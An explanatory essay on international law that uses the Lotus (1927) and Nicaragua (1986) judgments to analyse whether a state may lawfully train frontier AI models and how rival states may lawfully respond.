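# The Lotus presumption, the Nicaragua statement on armaments, and whether states may lawfully build frontier AI

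## What makes a state's conduct unlawful?

International law is the body of rules that binds states in their dealings with one another. It has no parliament, and its main court, the International Court of Justice in The Hague, can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Two rulings bear on whether states may lawfully build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the present court's predecessor, declared that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, in 1986, the present court found that the only rules limiting a state's level of armaments are those the state has accepted. Understanding either statement requires some idea of how a state breaks international law.

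Suppose State A trains a frontier model on its own territory. A has not used the model to attack anyone, and the model has harmed nobody. Officials in State B still think it could endanger their country. They can cite *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues that a state racing for AI dominance threatens its rivals whether it loses control of its AI or keeps control and has them at its mercy. B asks its lawyers whether A has broken the law.

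To show that A is acting unlawfully, B has to identify an obligation that A has breached. Danger alone does not make conduct illegal, even if B's fear is entirely justified.

### Where obligations come from

The usual list of sources is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, reproduced in UC Law SF's *International Law Research Guide*. The judges must apply treaties, custom and general principles of law. They may also consult earlier judgments and the writings of scholars, but only as "subsidiary means" of determining the rules. A judgment binds only the parties to the case, so what the judges said in *Lotus* and *Nicaragua* is evidence of the law, often weighty, but a lawyer can still argue that they got it wrong or that the law has since changed. Crawford writes in *The sources of international law* that the sources define the rules of the system, and that a candidate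 rule may count as international law if one or more of them attests to it.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. If B and forty other countries signed a treaty capping the size of training runs, A could stay out and have no obligations under it. An article on E-International Relations, a website on world politics, traces this to a nineteenth-century doctrine that a sovereign limits its own authority by agreeing to do so, and finds the same view preserved in Article 38. That is a fair description of treaties, but it fits the other sources listed in Article 38 less well.

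Customary international law is unwritten law formed by the general practice of states that they accept as legally required. Practice alone is not enough, since states do many things out of courtesy or convenience. A custom can bind states that have signed nothing, including those that stayed silent while it formed. On the orthodox view, a state can exempt itself only by objecting openly and persistently from early on. Even then, it remains bound by peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart. The International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change shows how far custom can bind states without their consent. *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, reads the opinion as confirming that all states have binding climate duties whether or not they take part in the climate treaties. It suggests that this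 may hold even for the United States, which has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement.

General principles of law are basic legal ideas that recur across national legal systems. The Permanent Court recognised *force majeure* as one of them. It excuses a failure to perform an obligation when an irresistible or unforeseen event made performance impossible. Consent plays only a small part, because a state that has accepted a principle in its own courts need not also have agreed to follow it internationally.

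The United Nations Security Council can also create obligations. When states join the UN, they consent in Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, including decisions they later oppose. The Council could in principle order A to stop training, but any of its five permanent members can veto such an order, so it will not pass if A is one of the five or has a close ally among them.

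A state can even bind itself through a promise it makes on its own. The International Law Commission (2007), the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law, gives the example of France, which undertook by a unilateral act to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. If A's government publicly promised not to train models above a certain size, and intended the promise to be binding, B might be able to rely on it as the source of A's obligation.

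### The two elements of a wrongful act

All of these sources supply what lawyers call primary rules, which set out what a state must or must not do. Secondary rules govern what follows when a state breaches a primary rule. The standard statement of the secondary rules is the Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has treated several of them as custom.

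Under Article 2 (International Law Commission, 2001), an action or omission is internationally wrongful if it is attributable to a state under international law and breaches an international obligation of that state. B's lawyers must show both attribution, meaning that the conduct was the state's, and breach, meaning that the conduct fell short of what the obligation required.

B's difficulties start with breach. According to the Commission's commentary, a state cannot breach its obligations merely "in the abstract". Finding a breach requires identifying a particular obligation, interpreting it, and comparing what it required with what the state did. Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, takes this approach to autonomous weapons, tying each example to an identifiable duty. A state that fields such a weapon without adequate testing or review violates its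 duty of legal review, which for parties to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions is in Article 36. A state that exports one may violate an arms control treaty.

Several further points from the Commission's commentary bear on A and B:

- The obligation must be in force for A when A acts. A treaty that A joins next year does not make this year's training run unlawful.
- Doing nothing can be a breach. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and failed to warn other states.
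- Damage is not always necessary. A state that promises by treaty to enact a uniform law, and does not enact it, is in breach even if nobody can show a loss. Other obligations bite only once some further event has happened. It depends on the obligation.
- The same goes for fault. Some rules require intent, as the ban on genocide does, and others require only a certain standard of care. The Articles contain no presumption either way.
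- A's own law settles nothing. A domestic licence for the training run is no defence to an international claim, and a training run that violates A's own AI statute is not for that reason an international wrong.

The point about damage could help B a good deal. If A owes a duty to control dangerous training runs, A may be in breach before the model has hurt anyone. But B can't use the Articles to show that A owes this duty, because the Commission deliberately left the content of primary rules out of them.

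### When a company builds the model

So far we have assumed that state A trains the model itself. More likely, a company in A is training it with private money and its own staff, which changes the question of attribution.

International law attributes to a state the conduct of its organs, from ministries to town halls, and of bodies that exercise governmental authority under its law. For example, a private railway with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets. International law generally does not attribute the conduct of private persons or companies to the state, but it does when the state instructed, directed or controlled that conduct.

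Funding and encouraging a group does not amount to controlling it. The leading authority is again the *Nicaragua* case, on a different point from armaments. The United States had heavily subsidized and otherwise supported the *contras*, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua wanted the court to treat everything they did as American conduct. The court refused, holding that the rebels' abuses would count as American acts only if the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. An international criminal tribunal later preferred a looser test of "overall control" in the *Tadić* case, but the Commission observed that the tribunal was dealing with individual criminal responsibility and which rules of war applied, not state responsibility.

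State ownership of a company is not enough to attribute the company's conduct to the state either. When an Iranian state-owned oil company seized property, the tribunal hearing American claims against Iran declined to attribute the seizure to the state, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. Tribunals have attributed a company's conduct to a state where there was evidence that the state used its ownership or control of the company to get a particular result.

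The training run is still the company's act even if A provides tax breaks and cheap electricity and A's ministers praise the launch. If A's defence ministry commissions and directs the run, the act is A's. Many arrangements will fall between these, and the Commission considers that each case depends on its facts, especially on whether the state's instructions or control related to the specific conduct complained of.

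B's other route, usually the better one, is to rely on the rule that a state is responsible for its own omissions, which may include failing to restrain a private party. In the Commission's example, a host state is not responsible, as such, when a crowd of private individuals seizes an embassy, but it is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it. Because the wrong is the state's own failure, there is no need to show that the crowd was acting for the government. The climate opinion takes the same approach. Chatham House notes that the judges did not go as far as creating direct obligations for businesses, but affirmed that states have a duty to regulate them. A state may therefore be responsible for lacking laws that would have limited its companies' emissions.

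A does not automatically have a duty to regulate its AI companies. Host states owe a specific duty to protect embassies, and the judges in the climate case found duties to prevent environmental harm. B would have to show that a comparable duty covers the training of AI models. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that a state which chooses to develop, acquire or deploy AI-enabled cyber capabilities assumes responsibility for the reasonably foreseeable consequences. This is plausible for deployment, since a cyber operation with violent enough effects may breach the ban on the use of force. For development alone, the argument is incomplete, because foreseeability helps to determine how careful A had to be only if some rule already required A to take care.

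### What turns on the answer

B asks whether A has acted unlawfully because it wants to know how it may respond. International law divides the possible responses into categories, and whether A broke the law matters much more for some than for others.

If state A breaches an obligation to state B, B may respond with a countermeasure, a non-forcible act that would otherwise breach B's obligations to A. For example, B might suspend a treaty right that A's airlines enjoy. The countermeasure must aim to bring A back into compliance, not to punish it, and must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible. B acts on its own assessment at its own risk, so if A turns out to have breached nothing, B may itself have acted unlawfully.

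Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. B can cut back diplomatic contacts, withdraw voluntary aid, or stop selling A advanced chips, unless it has bound itself not to. Because these acts are already lawful, B can take them even if A has done nothing unlawful.

A plea of necessity can excuse a breach, but it depends on the peril, not on anyone's guilt. B would have to show that breaking its obligation was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and that doing so did not seriously impair an essential interest of A or of the international community. B cannot use the plea if it contributed to the situation or if the obligation excludes the plea. One of the Commission's examples is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground outside British waters in 1967 and spilled oil towards the English coast. Britain bombed the wreck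 to burn off the oil. It offered no legal justification, and no state protested.

Only the countermeasure, then, requires that A has already broken the law. Whether building frontier AI is lawful therefore matters a great deal, even before we consider the sabotage of rival projects that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

### Two places to start

We have assumed so far that B must identify a rule prohibiting A's conduct, but we could instead require A to identify a rule permitting it.

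National law uses both defaults. In most countries a citizen may do whatever the law does not forbid, but a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it. The view that states may do whatever no rule of international law forbids is called the *Lotus* presumption, after the 1927 judgment. On that view B needs a prohibitive rule, which is one that forbids the conduct either by name or in general terms broad enough to cover it. On the opposite view, that conduct is unlawful unless authorised, A needs a permissive rule, which is one that authorises what the law would otherwise forbid. Parts of international law already work this way. The UN Charter bans the use of force, so a state that uses force must come within an exception such as self-defence.

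Most of the time the choice of default makes no difference. If a treaty in force for A bans training runs of this size, A acts unlawfully on either view. If a binding rule expressly entitles A to carry them out, A acts lawfully on either view. The two views come apart when no rule addresses the conduct, or when competent lawyers disagree about whether a rule exists or stretches far enough. B might argue, say, that general duties to prevent harm to other states reach the training of a model, and A might argue that they do not, and neither might be able to prove it. Under the *Lotus* presumption A then wins. Under the opposite default B wins, on exactly the same materials. (A court might also declare that the law gives no answer, a finding known as *non liquet*.)

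Under the Articles on State Responsibility, an act is wrongful only if it breaches an obligation. This seems to favour A, because a state with no obligation on the matter commits no wrong. But someone who prefers the stricter default can reply that the default is itself an obligation, a general duty not to do certain very dangerous things without authority. The Articles do not set the primary rules, which determine what obligations states have, so they cannot show whether this duty exists.

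If A succeeds in relying on the *Lotus* presumption, it establishes only a liberty, meaning that it has no duty to refrain from training the model. B does not have to help, trade or approve. If B responds by cutting off the supply of chips, and has never promised to keep supplying them, the same presumption also protects the embargo.

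## What did the Lotus judgment decide?

The *Lotus* presumption comes from a criminal case about a collision at sea. The case did not concern weapons or dangerous technology, and the judges split evenly over the result. Anyone who relies on it today needs to know which question the judges answered and how much of the judgment was necessary to answer it.

### The collision and the prosecution

*The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927), a judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, sets out the agreed facts. Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus*, bound for Constantinople, collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, a few miles off Lesbos. The *Boz-Kourt* broke in two and sank. Eight Turkish nationals died, and ten people survived. The *Lotus* reached Constantinople the next day. Lieutenant Demons, a Frenchman, was its officer of the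 watch at the time of the collision.

On 5 August the Turkish authorities asked Demons to come ashore and give evidence. They questioned and then arrested him, along with Hassan Bey, the captain of the *Boz-Kourt*. The victims' families had complained, and the public prosecutor charged both men with manslaughter. Nobody accused either of them of intending harm. Demons objected that a Turkish court had no jurisdiction, or legal power, to try him. The court overruled him, and in September it sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. Hassan Bey received a slightly heavier sentence.

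France protested that only French courts could try an officer of a French ship for something that happened on the high seas. Turkey did not object to taking the dispute to The Hague, and in October the two governments signed a special agreement submitting it to the Permanent Court.

### What France and Turkey asked

For centuries, foreigners in the Ottoman Empire had legal privileges known as the Capitulations, under which their own consuls could try them. The peace settlement signed at Lausanne in 1923 abolished the Capitulations. Article 15 of one of the Lausanne conventions required Turkey and the other parties to settle questions of jurisdiction in accordance with the principles of international law.

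In the special agreement, which followed that language, France and Turkey asked the Court whether Turkey had, contrary to Article 15, acted in conflict with the principles of international law by prosecuting Demons, and if so, which principles. A second question, about compensation for Demons, arose only if the answer to the first was yes.

France argued that the Turkish courts needed some title to jurisdiction that international law recognised. Turkey argued that its courts had jurisdiction as long as they did not conflict with a principle of international law. The Permanent Court of International Justice thought that Turkey's view better fitted the agreement submitting the case to it. In that agreement, the two governments had asked which principles, if any, the prosecution violated, rather than which principles allowed it, so the judges looked for a prohibition.

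This reason applies only to one agreement between two countries. If the agreement had asked whether international law entitled Turkey to prosecute Demons, the judges would, by the same reasoning, have looked for an entitlement. The *Lotus* presumption exists because they went on to say that the nature of international law also dictated this way of putting the question.

### Pages 18 and 19

The argument that made the case famous takes up less than two pages of the judgment. It runs roughly as follows:

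1. International law governs relations between independent states.
2. The rules that bind states come from their own free will, which they express in treaties or in usages that they generally accept as law.
3. Therefore nobody may presume a restriction on a state's independence.
4. The first and foremost restriction is that a state may not exercise its power in any form in another state's territory, unless a permissive rule allows it.
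5. Within its own territory, a state may apply its laws and use its courts even when the case concerns something that happened abroad. It has a wide discretion here, which only particular prohibitive rules limit.

In the third step, the Court requires France to prove any restriction that it says applied to Turkey. To conclude from this that states may do whatever the law does not forbid, we must also assume that a state is free wherever nobody can prove a restriction. The Court did say this in the fifth step, but it was discussing the reach of national laws and courts.

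The first two steps don't settle the matter either, because the dissenting judges mostly agreed with them. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Weiss* states that the only source of international law is the consensus of all nations, yet still concludes that Turkey had no right to try Demons. Wani's (和仁, 2026) close re-reading of the judgment, *常設国際司法裁判所Lotus号事件判決の再検討（1）*, points out that the dissenters, if anything, stressed the role of treaties and custom. If both sides can accept that states make the law by consent and still disagree about the default, the default must rest on something else.

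Under the fourth step, unlike the fifth, a state's conduct on another's territory is unlawful unless some rule permits it. Ships on the high seas enjoy similar protection, and the Court later gave the example of a warship that came upon a collision and sent an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence. The Court said this would undoubtedly break international law. The passage therefore contains both a freedom and a restriction. In the example of states A and B, A's lawyers would cite the freedom to defend a training run on A's own soil, and the restriction if B sent agents into A to switch off the data centre.

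The Permanent Court of International Justice gave two reasons for the fifth step. First, states had adopted a great variety of rules about when their courts could try events abroad, and other states had not objected. Second, if every court had to find a universally accepted permission before hearing such a case, many courts would be unable to act. Both reasons concern jurisdiction and have little bearing on whether a state is free to do something physically dangerous. Any argument that it is free to do so has to extend the passage by analogy.

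The Court added a qualification that Wani thinks earlier scholars have too often skipped. The judges said France's position would be tenable if international law generally prohibited states from extending their jurisdiction to events abroad, with exceptions, but they found that this was not the case under the law "as it stands at present".

On Wani's reading, this means that each field of international law can be organised in either of two ways. It may start from a general permission and add specific prohibitions, as with weapons used in war, where states have banned chemical and biological weapons individually. Or it may start from a general prohibition and add specific permissions, as with the use of force. We have to look at a field's treaties and customs to find out which arrangement governs it.

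This reading fits the text well, and it changes what B would have to argue about AI. B could accept everything in *Lotus* and still claim that states have placed dangerous AI development under a general prohibition, but it would need treaties or custom to support that claim. On the majority's approach, it would not be enough to argue that AI development should be prohibited by default because its dangers are so great.

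### Why Turkey won

Having decided to look for a prohibition, the Court considered three that France had proposed.

France first argued that a state may not try a foreigner for an offence abroad merely because the victim was one of its nationals. This basis for jurisdiction is called passive personality. The Court declined to decide whether France was right, because Turkey could also rely on the fact that the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship. For this purpose the judges treated a ship on the high seas like the territory of its flag state, the state where it is registered. Courts in many countries, including France, already treated an offence as committed at home if its effects occurred there, even when the offender had been abroad.

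Serdy (2026), a former government official who defends the judgment, says this part is often misread as endorsing passive personality or as declaring ships to be floating pieces of territory. On the second point, the Court only treated ships like territory so that the high seas would not be without law.

France next argued that the flag state alone has jurisdiction over everything that happens on board its ships on the high seas. The Court agreed that no other state may exercise authority over a ship there, but it found no rule that gave ships more protection than land. If somebody fires a gun in one country and kills a person in another, the second country can prosecute the shooter if it later catches him on its own territory.

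France's last argument was that a special custom had developed for collisions, since criminal prosecutions after them were rare and, it said, took place only in the courts of the flag state. The Court replied that even if states had usually refrained from prosecuting, this would show a custom only if they had done so because they believed they had a duty to. This reply is probably the most useful part of the judgment for later disputes about custom. The few national court decisions were divided. In two earlier collision cases, Italian and Belgian courts had tried foreign officers, and neither France nor Germany had protested.

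The same test would apply to AI. Even if every government had so far refrained from training models above a certain size, B would still have to show that they refrained because they thought the law required it, not because of the cost or because they had no use for such models.

The Court concluded that both countries had jurisdiction. The negligence occurred on the *Lotus* and the deaths on the *Boz-Kourt*, and there was no offence without both, so it was natural for each state to be able to try the whole incident. Turkey had broken no principle of international law and owed Demons nothing.

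### Six votes to six

Twelve judges heard the case, including one whom Turkey had appointed for it. They split six to six, and President Max Huber, who had voted for the judgment, broke the tie with his casting vote.

The even split understates the strength of the case on one point but reflects it fairly accurately on another. Moore voted against the judgment only because of Article 6 of the Turkish Penal Code, which allowed Turkey to punish foreigners for offences committed abroad against Turks (*Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore*). *Dissenting Opinion by Lord Finlay* stated that Turkey had put Demons on trial under this article. The majority thought the choice of article did not matter, since a wrong choice would be a mistake of Turkish law and the facts supported a prosecution on other grounds.

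But Moore agreed with the majority that no rule gave the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over fatal collisions, so the vote on that question was seven to five. He reached this conclusion by what he called a somewhat independent course of reasoning, so we can't count him as a seventh vote for everything on pages 18 and 19.

The sharpest attack on those pages came from Loder, the Court's former president. In *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, he described Turkey's case as the contention that "every door is open unless it is closed by treaty or by established custom". He said that the majority had accepted this contention and that it conflicted with the spirit of international law. The blunt version of the *Lotus* presumption, that everything not prohibited is permitted, appears in his dissent and not in the majority's judgment.

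Loder thought the independence of states logically implied a different default, that no state's criminal law applies outside its territory. He allowed exceptions for a state's own nationals and for offences against its security or credit, but only if states had accepted them, and he held that courts must read them narrowly. Weiss similarly held that a state's sovereignty stops at the frontier. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Altamira* also starts from territorial jurisdiction. Nyholm argued that national laws cannot by themselves create an international custom, which requires acts of states in their relations with one another. His argument is awkward for the majority, which had relied on the variety of national laws, although only to show that no prohibition existed.

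All of these judges objected to a state extending its authority to an event on a foreign ship. Their arguments about territory do not count against what a state does at home, where Loder and Weiss thought its authority was strongest. A government that trains a model on its own soil therefore has a stronger territorial claim than Turkey had. But training the model could endanger other countries, which trying one man for manslaughter did not. For scholars who read *Lotus* as a rule about the coexistence of states, that difference may be decisive.

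### Did the Court need the broad statement?

Suppose that the judges had adopted France's approach and demanded a permissive rule. Would Turkey have lost?

The Permanent Court of International Justice said that it would make no difference to adopt France's approach, which assumed that criminal jurisdiction was territorial unless an exception applied. No treaty said so, so France first had to prove that this was a custom, and such a custom would itself restrict states. On either approach, then, one must first look for a prohibition. The Court added that the absence of a rule reserving collision cases to the flag state would amount to a special permission.

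Wani disagrees, and the objection seems right. The first half of the Court's argument shows only that France had to prove its general prohibition. If France had proved it, the Court's failure to find a narrower prohibition on collision prosecutions would not have removed the general one. Turkey would have needed an actual permission from state practice, and states other than the flag state had generally not prosecuted in collision cases. Their restraint was too ambiguous to prove a duty to abstain, but it could hardly prove a right to prosecute. On this analysis, the two defaults would have produced opposite results.

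Turkey could also have won on territorial grounds, as the majority itself observed, because the victims died on a Turkish ship. Even Loder conceded that every state may try a foreigner who commits an offence within its territory, so the accusation against Turkey would collapse if the offence had taken place on the *Boz-Kourt*. He denied only that it had taken place there. He would locate a crime where its effects occurred if somebody shot across a border or posted a bomb, because such a criminal means to do harm in the other place, but Demons had not meant to harm anyone. Moore, by contrast, thought that practically every law-governed state recognised a right to punish acts that take effect on its territory, and that this applied to ships as well.

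Whether Turkey could have found a permission therefore depends on how we describe the practice. States rarely tried foreign officers after collisions, but they commonly tried people whose conduct abroad had effects at home. If the second description is the relevant one, the judges could have ruled for Turkey without deciding what happens when the law neither permits nor prohibits an act.

The broad statement was part of the majority's reasoning, but the majority didn't need it to decide the case. B's lawyers can fairly argue that *Lotus* therefore carries less weight as an authority, but this doesn't show that the statement was wrong.

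### What later treaties reversed

The rule that the Court applied to collisions is much narrower than the principle on pages 18 and 19. As Serdy formulates the rule, the flag state of each ship may try an offence alleged to have caused the collision, provided that at least one element of the offence occurred on board that ship.

States reversed this rule in a convention signed at Brussels in 1952, and again in Article 11 of the 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas and Article 97 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under all three treaties, only the flag state of the ship on which the accused was serving and the accused's state of nationality may prosecute over a collision on the high seas. Demons was a French national serving on a French ship, so only France could have prosecuted him under these treaties.

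It is less clear why states wanted the change so much. The usual explanation is that the shipping industry objected, but Wani has found no persuasive account of why it objected so strongly or why collisions deserved special treatment. One suggestion, based on a warning in a report to the International Law Commission in the early 1950s, is that a port state that arrests a captain in effect arrests the ship. Something like this nearly happened to the *Lotus*. According to France's pleadings, the crew refused to leave without Demons, and the ship sailed eight hours late, after the captain, embassy staff and the company's agent had persuaded them to go. Another is that the captain of a damaged ship might avoid the nearest port for fear of prosecution.

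The treaties are consistent with the broad principle that a state is free until it accepts a prohibition, because here states accepted one. The Court had already mentioned that states were trying to draft conventions to limit their discretion over jurisdiction. But the treaties do not prove the principle, because someone who thought *Lotus* was wrong from the beginning could see them as a correction.

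An arbitral tribunal followed a similar approach to jurisdiction in 2020, in the *Enrica Lexie* dispute between Italy and India. Italian marines guarding an Italian merchant ship had shot dead two Indian fishermen, whom they mistook for pirates, about 20 miles off the Indian coast. As Serdy explains, the tribunal held that Article 97, the special rule for collisions, did not apply. The marines had no part in setting the ship's course or speed, so the shooting was not an "incident of navigation". India therefore had jurisdiction alongside Italy, much as Turkey had alongside France, but it could not try the marines because the tribunal found that they were immune as Italian officials. Serdy calls the decision a belated, if only implied, confirmation of the reasoning in *Lotus*. It confirms the reasoning about effects on board a ship, but it is poor evidence for the principle that states are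 free wherever the law is silent, because the tribunal could find for India on the same territorial ground that was available to Turkey.

The law of jurisdiction has since moved towards France's position. Serdy notes that modern textbooks list the situations in which a state has jurisdiction, whereas the Court asked what stopped a state from exercising it. Wani observes that many scholars now require a recognised basis for jurisdiction, and so in effect treat the field as starting from a general prohibition. If these scholars are right, the default has changed in the field that *Lotus* was about. That is compatible with the judgment, which described the law as it stood in 1927, but it means that A cannot rely on *Lotus* to ensure that AI development will always remain in a field where states start out free.

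### Freedom to act and freedom from other rules

Serdy collects misreadings of the judgment, and the one that matters most for AI concerns the broad principle. People correctly observe that no rule prohibits some activity, and they call this a right to carry it out. They then treat the right as absolute, so that it excuses any other breach committed along the way. Serdy replies that *Lotus* does not support that last step at all.

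Suppose that no rule forbids A to train its model, but the data centre's cooling system poisons a river that A promised B it would protect. A has broken its promise, and it is no defence that the training run was lawful.

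## What did the Nicaragua judgment say about armaments?

In 1986, the International Court of Justice, the Permanent Court's successor, took much the same approach in *Nicaragua* as its predecessor had in *Lotus*. The United States had accused Nicaragua of arming too heavily, and the Court considered whether that gave the United States a legal ground for its response. B has the same question about A's AI programme.

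### The dispute

In July 1979, rebels led by the Sandinista National Liberation Front overthrew Nicaragua's president, Anastasio Somoza. The United States at first gave the new government economic aid, but cut it off in 1981, citing reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. It then began to support the *contra* rebels. In early 1984 it laid mines in Nicaraguan waters, and it was also behind attacks on ports, oil installations and a naval base.

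Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in April 1984. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, lost on that point in November, and announced in January 1985 that it would take no further part in the case. When one side doesn't take part, the Court must still satisfy itself that the other side's claim is sound before ruling for it. In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986), the Court therefore looked for defences that the United States might have raised.

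The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation about disputes arising under multilateral treaties. The Court respected the reservation, so it could not directly apply much of the written law, including the UN Charter. It relied mainly on customary international law, along with a 1956 commercial treaty between the United States and Nicaragua.

### Five American complaints

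Before it withdrew from the case, the United States had argued that it was acting in collective self-defence by helping El Salvador and other neighbours of Nicaragua resist armed attack by Nicaragua. The Court rejected this argument by twelve votes to three. It then considered, on its own initiative, whether the American actions could be countermeasures against Nicaragua's alleged interference in El Salvador, and held that only the victims of that interference could have taken countermeasures.

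That left a list of other complaints. In July 1985, six months after the United States walked out, Congress had made a formal finding about what Nicaragua's government had done wrong. One item was that it had "built up an army beyond the needs of immediate self-defense", at its own people's expense and to the alarm of the region. In paragraph 257, the International Court of Justice asked whether anything in Nicaragua's conduct "might legally warrant counter-measures by the United States", and it went through the complaints in turn:

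- Congress thought the government had broken pledges that it made to the Organization of American States in 1979, including one to hold free elections. The Court accepted that a state can bind itself on such matters, but it found that Nicaragua had made only political promises. Even a binding promise would have been owed to the Organization, not to the United States, and would not have justified force.
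- Congress also objected that Nicaragua was becoming a totalitarian Communist dictatorship. The Court replied that a state does not violate customary law by adhering to a doctrine.
- Nicaragua had aligned itself with the Soviet Union and its allies. No customary rule, the Court said, prevents a state from coordinating its foreign policy with another state's.
- On human rights, the Court did not find that Nicaragua was free to do as it liked. But the human rights treaties had their own monitoring arrangements, which had worked, and nobody protects human rights by mining ports and arming rebels.
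- The last complaint was about the "militarization of Nicaragua", and the Court answered it with the armaments statement.

A complaint could therefore fail because Nicaragua had no obligation, because it owed the obligation to somebody else, or because the United States responded unlawfully. The complaint about elections failed on all three grounds, and the complaint about human rights failed because of the American response. The complaint about the army failed because Nicaragua had no obligation, so the Court did not need to consider the other grounds.

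B faces the same obstacles. If A promised a third country, C, not to train models above a certain size and then trained one, A would wrong C. But on the Court's reasoning about the 1979 pledges, B could not hold A to that promise, because A did not make it to B.

### The wording of paragraph 269

The United States said that Nicaragua's militarization was excessive and proved its aggressive intent. The International Court of Justice thought it "irrelevant and inappropriate" to rule on this allegation. It explained that international law can limit a sovereign state's level of armaments only through rules that the state has accepted, and that this is true of every state.

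So the judges never decided whether Nicaragua's army was too big. The legal answer would have been the same however far the army exceeded the country's needs. If the armaments statement applies to AI, B gains nothing by proving that A's data centres far exceed what A needs for its defence.

The Court's answer to the other half of the allegation, about aggressive intent, is less satisfying. Lawful acts can be evidence of an unlawful plan. A man may lawfully buy a crowbar, a van and a street map, but if a bank is later robbed, a jury may still consider those purchases relevant. Similarly, although no rule limits a state's weapons, they may still be evidence of what it intends. Perhaps the judges thought they had already dealt with aggression when they rejected the plea of self-defence, but they didn't say so in this paragraph.

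The word "level" suggests that the Court was talking about how many arms a state has, not what it does with them. A state breaks no general rule by keeping arms for its own army, but the Court found elsewhere in the judgment that supplying them to rebels in another country may well be unlawful intervention, and may even breach the ban on the use of force.

It is less clear whether "level" also covers the kind of weapon. Congress had complained that the army was too large, not that a type of arms was especially dangerous. The judges therefore did not need to consider an armament that might harm other countries even if its owner never decided to use it. This is a significant gap when applying the armaments statement to frontier AI, because a state might lose control of the model it built.

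The hardest phrase to interpret is "accepted by the State concerned, by treaty or otherwise". "Otherwise" must include binding promises that a state makes on its own, since the Court looked for such a promise when it examined the 1979 pledges. It arguably also includes Security Council decisions, given the consent in Article 25 of the UN Charter. It is unclear whether a state that stayed silent while a customary rule was forming counts as having accepted it.

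If silence counts as acceptance, the armaments statement adds little to the ordinary law, because a custom limiting armaments could develop and bind State A in the usual way. If silence is not enough, armaments are a special case in which each state can veto limits on its own arms, and State A could ignore a limit that all other countries regarded as law.

The wording helps A's lawyers somewhat. On alliances, the Court said only that no customary rule prevented Nicaragua from forming them. On armaments, it went further and described what any limiting rule would need, referring to acceptance by the individual state rather than by states in general. A's lawyers could add that when the judges applied the customary ban on intervention to the United States, they took care to show that the United States had repeatedly endorsed it.

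But the Court gave no reason for treating armaments differently from other subjects. In the same judgment it applied the ordinary test for custom, and it never said that each state must also consent individually. It would be odd for the judges to create a major exception to the theory of custom in half a sentence without saying so. The better reading is probably that "otherwise" includes custom formed in the usual way.

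The final words, that the principle is "valid for all States without exception", are easier to interpret. Congress's case was largely about what sort of government Nicaragua had. In reply, the Court ruled out a stricter limit for governments that others distrust, so B cannot argue that A has less right to arm because A is a dictatorship or has unpleasant allies. B gets the same protection if A complains about B's weapons.

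### Domestic policy and threats of force

Two other paragraphs show how far this freedom goes. In paragraph 258, the Court stated that a state's domestic policy is a matter for that state alone, "provided of course that it does not violate any obligation of international law". If A defends its training run as industrial policy, whether the run is a matter for A alone still depends on whether A has any international obligations about it, which is what A and B disagree about.

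Judge Schwebel, a fierce critic of the Court, agreed with it on this point. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (Schwebel, 1986) quotes an older opinion of the Permanent Court, which said that the line between domestic and international matters is relative and moves as international relations develop. A state that has complete discretion over something can later give up part of it by making a promise.

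Schwebel, the American judge, disagreed with the majority over what counts as a promise. He thought the 1979 pledges bound Nicaragua, because other American states had recognised the new government in exchange for them and because a commitment doesn't have to take the form of a treaty. The majority found no sign that anyone had intended a legal undertaking.

This disagreement could matter for AI. Suppose A's government tells an international summit that it will not train models above a certain size, and other governments relax their export controls in return. Schwebel's reasoning would give them a decent argument that A is now under an obligation. Under the majority's approach, they would need evidence that A meant to bind itself legally, and the usual language of summit declarations would not give them much. (None of this would have helped the United States on armaments. The pledges that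 Schwebel described concerned elections, human rights and a non-aligned foreign policy, not the size of the army.)

International law forbids states to threaten force as well as to use it, and Nicaragua suggested that American military manoeuvres near its borders were a threat. In paragraph 227, the International Court of Justice was not satisfied that they were, "in the circumstances in which they were held", even though it found in the same part of the judgment that the United States had mined Nicaragua's waters and attacked its ports. If those manoeuvres were not an unlawful threat, it will be difficult to show that a state threatens anyone merely by building something at home.

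Still, the finding is narrow. The Court did not explain which circumstances mattered, and it did not hold that manoeuvres can never be a threat. The armaments statement also does not make threats lawful. If A finishes its model and then announces that it will disable B's power grid unless B gives up a disputed island, A has threatened force, even though A was free to build the model.

### Holding or passing remark?

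The armaments statement is hard to classify as either a holding, which a court needs to decide the case, or a remark made in passing.

If the judges had found a legal limit on armies and ruled that Nicaragua had exceeded it, the United States would still have lost on the main points. It had mined Nicaraguan waters and armed rebels, and the Court could have replied, as it did about human rights, that a state may not use force to correct this sort of wrong. To that extent, the judges could have decided the case without the armaments statement.

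But the United States had also done things the Court did not classify as force. It had flown over Nicaragua without permission, which violated Nicaragua's sovereignty, and it had given the *contras* money, which was unlawful intervention. If Nicaragua had broken an obligation to the United States, the United States might have had some basis for excusing some of this conduct. The armaments statement removed one possible basis. It answered a question the Court had expressly asked, so it was more than an aside.

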